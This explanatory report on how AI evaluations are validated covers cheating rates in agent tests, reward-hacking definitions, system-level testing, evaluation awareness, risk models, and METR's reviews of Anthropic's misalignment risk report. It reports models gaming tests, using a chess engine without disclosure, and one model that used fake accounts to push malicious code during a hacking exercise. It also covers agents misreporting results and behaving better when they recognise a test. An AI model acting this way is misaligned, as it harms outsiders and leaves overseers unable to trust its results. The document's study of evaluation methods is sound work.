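Later studies found far more cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, defines cheating as any attempt to reach a goal through an action outside the task's scope or against its rules. All five models tried it in the institute's hacking tests. 茄子's Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (2026) gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. AISI regards its figures as lower bounds because its automatic monitor may miss some attempts. It also reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results and knows of no successful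 cheating in them.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and found that 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. It contrasts this with CAISI's 0.3%, but CAISI's figure is a share of all logs, not just passes. The models passed 41.5% of the time, so about 15% of all their runs were passes with cheating. That is about 50 times CAISI's rate, rather than the 120 times obtained by comparing the published percentages directly. CAISI's models and tasks were also different. Counting the cheated passes as failures lowers the average success rate to 26.1%. This may understate the models' ability, because some might have solved those tasks honestly if they had been unable to cheat.

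Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It tests 20 models in 25 private scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, cheating in 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself but also sells private evaluations to developers.

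| Source | What counts | Share of what | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Successful cheating | All logs from a benchmark | 0.1% to 4.8% |
| AISI | Attempts, successful or not | All runs | 7.8% to 14.1% |
| Kouremetis | Successful cheating | Passes only | 37.1% |
| Gray Swan | Cheating on ordinary tasks | Runs, averaged over 25 scenarios | 0.8% to 62.8% |

Gray Swan's rate measures a tendency to cheat, so 62.8% doesn't mean most of Gemini 3.8 Flash's benchmark passes are false. The average also depends on the choice of scenarios. An agent that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24 gets 4%, and so does an agent that cheats 4% of the time in every scenario. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences near the top of the ranking mean little, but the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance.

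The results also depend on how cheating is defined. By Faisal's account, Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. Some people would call that carelessness rather than cheating. A stricter definition would lower the rates, and could change the ranking if some models are careless and others deliberately fool graders.

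Whether a model takes a shortcut can depend on how the test is worded. In a small experiment in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra model that a test would measure its ability to beat the best chess programs. The model used a chess engine in all 20 games and never disclosed it. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, the model used the engine in none of five games. Five games are few, but this result would be very unlikely if the definition had made no difference.

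Whether the first 20 games count as cheating depends on the purpose of the test. CAISI goes by what the evaluator intended, whether or not the prompt stated it. This makes sense for a test of capability, because a win with an engine doesn't measure how well the model itself plays chess. But the games are weak evidence that the model tends to break rules, since a model trained to use tools could reasonably think it was allowed to use them. Cheating after a clear prohibition is much better evidence. When Kouremetis added increasingly strict warnings, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more after a warning. Evaluators who publish a cheating rate should therefore report separately the runs in which the agent broke an explicit rule.

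## Whether test results hold in real use

Suppose the insurance company corrects its answer key and removes the shortcut with the word "excluded", so that its 200 items measure whether a model can apply a policy to a loss. The test now has good construct validity. Its result has external validity only if the model does about as well on real claims, in which customers leave out facts, attach blurred photographs and ask about two losses at once. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the science that independent experts wrote for governments, calls this problem an "evaluation gap", meaning that results from before a model's release don't reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice.

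Part of the gap can come from a difference between the mix of cases in the test and in real use, which is fairly easy to correct. Suppose half of the insurer's test items are simple and half are complex, and the model gets 90% of the simple ones and 58% of the complex ones right, for an average of 74%. If 80% of real claims are simple, the insurer should expect an accuracy of 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 58%, or about 84%. This correction works only for kinds of claim that appear in the test. If no test item has a missing fact, reweighting can't show how well the model handles claims that do.

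### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied for first place. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested these two and four other models on tasks that Epoch's staff do. Graded by hand, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. No model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

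Epoch had run a similar study in October with slightly older models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

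The score is the share of rubric items that the work satisfied, judged by the standards Epoch applies to its staff. Epoch would be content to automate a task if the model scored 100%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that a score of 65% doesn't mean the model saves 65% of the labour, because it may have met the easier items. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. That experiment might satisfy many rubric items and still be useless until someone noticed the mistake and reran it.

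Several features of benchmarks could explain why the index missed the difference. Hong and colleagues note that benchmarks often contain only easily graded tasks and developers sometimes train models for the benchmarks. In October, models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement. In November, Hong found that models relied on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings, and preferred their own output to better human work. An LLM judge with the same preference would have been a poor substitute for grading by hand.

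The model with the higher overall score can also be the weaker one at a particular kind of work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives an example from an earlier version of the index, where GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. A company that mostly writes software would have chosen the wrong model if it had relied on the overall score.

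The 17-point gap between the two models is uncertain. If the November run also used 11 tasks with one attempt each, and the gap varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% interval would run from about 4 to 30 points. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the interval would include zero. Epoch's cybersecurity index is probably better at separating models that are further apart. Models with downloadable weights trail the leaders on the index, and in October they struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

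Epoch also removes tasks that models have mastered. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing such tasks keeps the test difficult, but the November result therefore covers only the remaining tasks, not everything Epoch's staff do.

Another test of professional work ranked the same two models in the opposite order. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design, although they found it weak at software engineering. They chose the fields where they expect the most advanced models to matter most and left out others, such as government and real estate. Both rankings could be right, since a research institute and a law firm need different things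 from a model. The insurer would learn little from either ranking about how well a model handles claims, but it could use either to help decide which models to try.

### Testing the system instead of the model

The insurer's customers will use the model only through a chatbot that searches the company's policies, passes what it finds to the model, and filters the answer. The Network's members agreed that evaluators should test such systems but left open how. Singapore AISI says in *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) that the test should reproduce the setting in which people will use the system.

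The setting changes what counts as a failure. A model on its own may invent a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot may invent a refund policy. If the chatbot can also act, it may pay the wrong refund, or tell a customer that it has paid a refund when it hasn't.

A system can perform poorly even when its model is good. Suppose the insurer's search finds the right clause 90% of the time, the model applies it correctly 95% of the time, and the filter lets through 96% of correct answers. If a customer gets a correct answer only when all three steps work, the success rate is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.96, or about 82%. Raising the model's accuracy to 97% would add less than two percentage points, while improving the search to 97% would add about six. Singapore AISI recommends testing the components separately when a system does badly, which would help the insurer decide which one to improve.

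Singapore AISI advises evaluators to test a system the way people use it, with the same tools, filters and memory of earlier conversations, but isolated from live systems to avoid effects such as issuing real refunds. It also recommends that test cases include vague and hostile requests and cover different kinds of users. For a tool that writes medical notes, evaluators should use clinician-patient summaries rather than multiple-choice questions.

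Evaluators should look at what an agent did as well as what it achieved. If an insurer requires a fixed procedure, such as checking a customer's identity before opening a file, the order of steps matters. On a more open task, an agent may reach the right result by an unexpected route, so it is fairer to check the final state, such as whether the file contains the correct amount. Singapore AISI also recommends comparing what an agent did with what it claims to have done.

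No universal pass mark exists for such systems, so Singapore AISI suggests two kinds of threshold. Some failures are unacceptable at any rate, and evaluators should keep fixing and retesting until they disappear. For other failures, evaluators can compare the system with its previous version, a similar product or human performance. It is hard to verify that a system meets the first kind of threshold. If the insurer runs 300 test conversations and none reveals another customer's data, the true leak rate could still be as high as 1%. With 10,000 conversations a month, that rate would mean 100 leaks a month, which is one reason to keep monitoring after launch.

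Testing whole systems takes expertise that many companies lack. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot in which Singapore matched 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations that were using AI applications. Singapore AISI acknowledges that the results of such tests are hard to compare because each test is tied to its setting. Tests of the model alone are therefore still useful for narrowing the choice of model. They are also essential for judging the risk of misuse, because a criminal with a copy of the model would build a different system, without safeguards such as the insurer's filter.

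### Open settings, field studies and trials

A more realistic test usually costs more and gives the evaluator less control. Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose testing agents in open settings, where the agents carry out a long task using real websites and accounts. The table compares this method with three others the insurer could use.

| Method | What the insurer would do | What it adds | Main weakness |
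|---|---|---|---|
| Test in an open setting | Have an agent handle a few whole claims, including emails and phone calls | Obstacles that nobody thought to put in a benchmark | Few runs, hard to repeat, may affect outsiders |
| Shadow run | Have the system decide live claims while staff make the decisions that count | Real cases without risk to customers | Customers never react to its answers |
| Field study | Compare overturned decisions before and after launch | Real consequences | Other things may change at the same time |
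| Randomised trial | Assign claims at random to staff with or without the system | Isolates the system's effect | Slow and expensive |

An open-setting test may include only a few runs, so it is better for finding problems than for measuring how common they are. If an agent fails because a repair shop answers its email with a question, the insurer has found a problem it could not have found with its 200 items, but it can't estimate from that one failure how many claims will go wrong.

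A field study covers many more cases but can mislead in other ways. Suppose the share of decisions that senior staff overturn falls from 10% to 7% after launch. The system may have helped, or a mild winter may have brought fewer difficult claims about storm damage. A randomised trial would distinguish between these explanations, but detecting a fall of that size with 80% power requires about 1,350 claims in each group. By the time the insurer has collected and checked them, the developer may have replaced the model. The insurer could reduce the delay by running the new version alongside the old one, without acting on its decisions, and repeating the trial only if the two versions' decisions differ much.

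None of these methods works well for dangerous abilities, since nobody can run a field study of attacks on hospitals. Even a test in an open setting can go badly wrong. In August 2026, UK AISI reported on a hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the scope of the test, affecting real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code. The institute no longer provides internet access by default in its hacking tests.

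The incident revealed behaviour that a sealed environment could not have shown in the same form. But the rate of nine out of 43 (21%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 35%) doesn't apply to ordinary use because, unlike the insurer's chatbot, the model was running without its usual safeguards and had been told to hack something.

### When a model recognises a test

A test can also be unrealistic in ways that a model detects but a person does not. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, threatens external validity because the model may behave differently when it does not detect a test. The International AI Safety Report found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

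In the hacking exercise, Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, and newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum reports that the two organisations disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they knew they were being evaluated.

The same test results could support either explanation. Suppose an older model never recognises a test and misbehaves in 10% of runs. A newer model recognises 80% of tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 10% of the rest. Its overall rate of misbehaviour in testing is 2%, which looks like a fivefold improvement. But in real use, if nothing resembles a test, it will misbehave as often as the older model did.

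The easiest way to measure a model's awareness of being tested is to search its written reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test". These remarks show that the model has considered the possibility, but their absence is weak evidence that it hasn't, because a model can detect a cue without writing about it. Training could also make a model less likely to mention tests without making it any worse at recognising them.

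Discarding the runs with such remarks doesn't solve the problem, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Suppose a model recognises the test in 60 of 100 runs but mentions it in only 15. Discarding those 15 leaves 85 runs, and the model recognised the test in 45 of them, or 53%.

Evaluators can also show the model records from both tests and real use and ask it which are which. They need both kinds because a model that calls everything a test would be right about every test. This method measures whether the model can tell the difference when asked, which isn't the same as whether it recognized a test during the task, because the question itself might prompt it to look for signs of one.

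Recognising a test undermines the validity of the result only if it changes the model's behaviour, and evaluators need an experiment to find out whether it does. They could run the same task in several versions, from obviously artificial to indistinguishable from real use, and compare how often the model misbehaves. If the newer models in the hacking dispute behaved just as well in versions they couldn't tell from real use, that would support the explanation based on training. If they behaved worse as the realism increased, awareness of being tested would be the more likely cause, provided the task had not also become harder or more tempting.

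Evaluators who can see inside a model can also look for patterns of internal activity that appear when the model reads tests but not when it reads records of real use, then suppress those patterns and run the evaluation again. More misbehaviour afterwards would suggest that recognising the test had reduced it. But the intervention could damage the model's judgement in general, so evaluators should suppress unrelated patterns of the same strength for comparison. Outside evaluators who can only send messages to the model can't use this method.

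If a model breaks into a server during a test, it has shown that it can do so, even if it knew it was being tested. But awareness of being tested undermines claims about how a model tends to behave, and claims that it lacks an ability, since it might have held back. Developers rely on both kinds of claim when they argue that a model is safe.

### From a test result to a claim about risk

Evaluators can't tell how much harm to expect from a test result alone, even one that holds in real use. They also need a *risk model*, or threat model, which UK AISI describes as a theory of how the characteristic being measured could lead to harm. The Network left the use of risk models an open question because not every evaluation measures risk.

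Suppose a government wants to know how a model would affect attacks on hospital networks. Its risk model might be:

extra successful attacks a year = attempts a year × share of attackers who use the model × increase in their success rate

If criminals attempt 200 attacks a year, use the model in a quarter of them, and the model raises their chance of success from 2% to 4%, the result is 200 × 0.25 × 0.02, or one extra successful attack a year. An evaluation can inform only the estimate of how much the model raises the chance of success, and only indirectly, because a score on hacking puzzles doesn't measure that increase. The number of attempts and the share that use the model have to come from police records, intelligence or informed guesses.

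The uncertainty in those numbers can easily exceed the uncertainty in the test. If there could be anywhere from 100 to 400 attempts, and the share of attackers using the model could be anywhere from 10% to 60%, the estimate ranges from 0.2 to 4.8 extra attacks. This 24-fold range doesn't yet include any error in the evaluation, so testing the model on another thousand puzzles would hardly narrow it.

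Such a calculation can make guesses look more precise than they are, which is a reason to publish a range instead of a single figure. Anyone who goes from "the model solved 60% of the puzzles" to "the risk is low" without a risk model is still making assumptions about attackers, but hasn't stated them. A written risk model lets a security expert object to a specific number. It can also show which test is worth running. If the result depends most on the share of attackers who would use the AI model, studying how criminals use existing models may be more useful than writing more puzzles.

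### Anthropic's argument and METR's reviews

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report makes a much longer argument of this kind. Its section on misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend, contains eight main claims. In summary, Anthropic argues that:

- its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly;
- the misalignment it knows about is unlikely to do much harm;
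- severe misalignment that it has missed, and that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, is very unlikely;
- hidden misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is also unlikely to do much harm;
- its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment;
- the safeguards are "somewhat likely" to do the same for pervasive misalignment it has missed;
- it has considered the important ways that harm could happen;
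- the risk that someone has deliberately made a model misaligned is low.

Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking that it has not missed severe, pervasive misalignment, and only one is its assessment of its current models. The other three are its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, and an analysis of how it trained the current models.

Four lines of evidence are much stronger than one if they can't all fail for the same reason. But if models recognise tests, Anthropic's assessments of its earlier and current models and its tests of covert ability could all be wrong in the same way. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that capabilities or tendencies change suddenly as models grow.

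Suppose that by "very unlikely" Anthropic means a 5% chance that such misalignment exists, and by "somewhat likely" a 60% chance that the safeguards would stop it from causing a catastrophe. The chance that it exists and the safeguards would fail is then 5% × 40%, or 2%. If evaluation awareness had hidden the signs and the first figure should have been 20%, the result would be 8%. Anthropic may have other numbers in mind, but the result would still be proportional to the first figure.

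METR, the independent evaluator, has reviewed several of these arguments. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

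The two organisations therefore reached a similar verdict but disagreed about how well the evidence supported it. This matters for the next model. A more capable model with the same safeguards might also be acceptable if the risk is low because the safeguards work, but if it is low because the models can't do enough damage, the argument that the risk is low gets weaker with each release.

METR has reached similar conclusions about another section, on AI that automates research and development. In its May review of the February report, METR (2026) did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers the August report. The table compares the three reviews.

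| Review | Subject | What METR saw | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Automated research, February report | The report and some non-public material | Report did not adequately support its conclusion |
| October | Misalignment, August report | Anthropic's internal version of the report only | Risk probably low, evidence inadequate |
| November | Automated research, August report | A private version and extensive non-public data | Risk low, but models may have crossed an early warning threshold |

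A verdict of "low risk" doesn't show that a model is below an early warning threshold, because such a threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high, so that the developer has time to prepare. METR could therefore agree with Anthropic about the danger from its July models and still find it plausible that the models had passed a point at which Anthropic should have been taking more precautions.

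### How independent the evaluators are

These reviews are valuable because the developer did not write them. In a keynote summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, criticised the standard practice in which companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Anthropic's report includes a review of its risk assessment by its own model, Claude, which might catch errors of logic but can't count as an outside opinion.

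METR was not fully independent in October either. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or blocked its publication. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic redacted nothing and that none of their conclusions changed, although they made minor changes after its comments. The critical verdict is good evidence that Anthropic did not use its veto to suppress criticism. But a veto makes favourable reviews harder to interpret. If a developer commissions ten reviews, four of them critical, and blocks three of the critical ones, the public will see six favourable reviews and one critical one.

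More access for evaluators can also leave readers with less to check. METR saw far more of Anthropic's data for its November work, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and could disclose when a finding depended heavily on something redacted. It also listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

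Readers of the November assessment therefore have to trust METR's judgement about redacted evidence they cannot check. That is a lot to ask, because METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. The October review shows that redacted details can matter, since examples missing from the public version of the risk report led Jurkovic and colleagues to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

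The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions on who owns evaluators and how they are paid address a different threat to independence, so an evaluator could meet both and still be unable to publish its evidence. One solution would be to let a second evaluator, chosen by someone other than the developer, examine the same confidential material and reach its own conclusion before seeing the first evaluator's. If the two disagreed, the public would learn that the evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, without the developer having to reveal its secrets.
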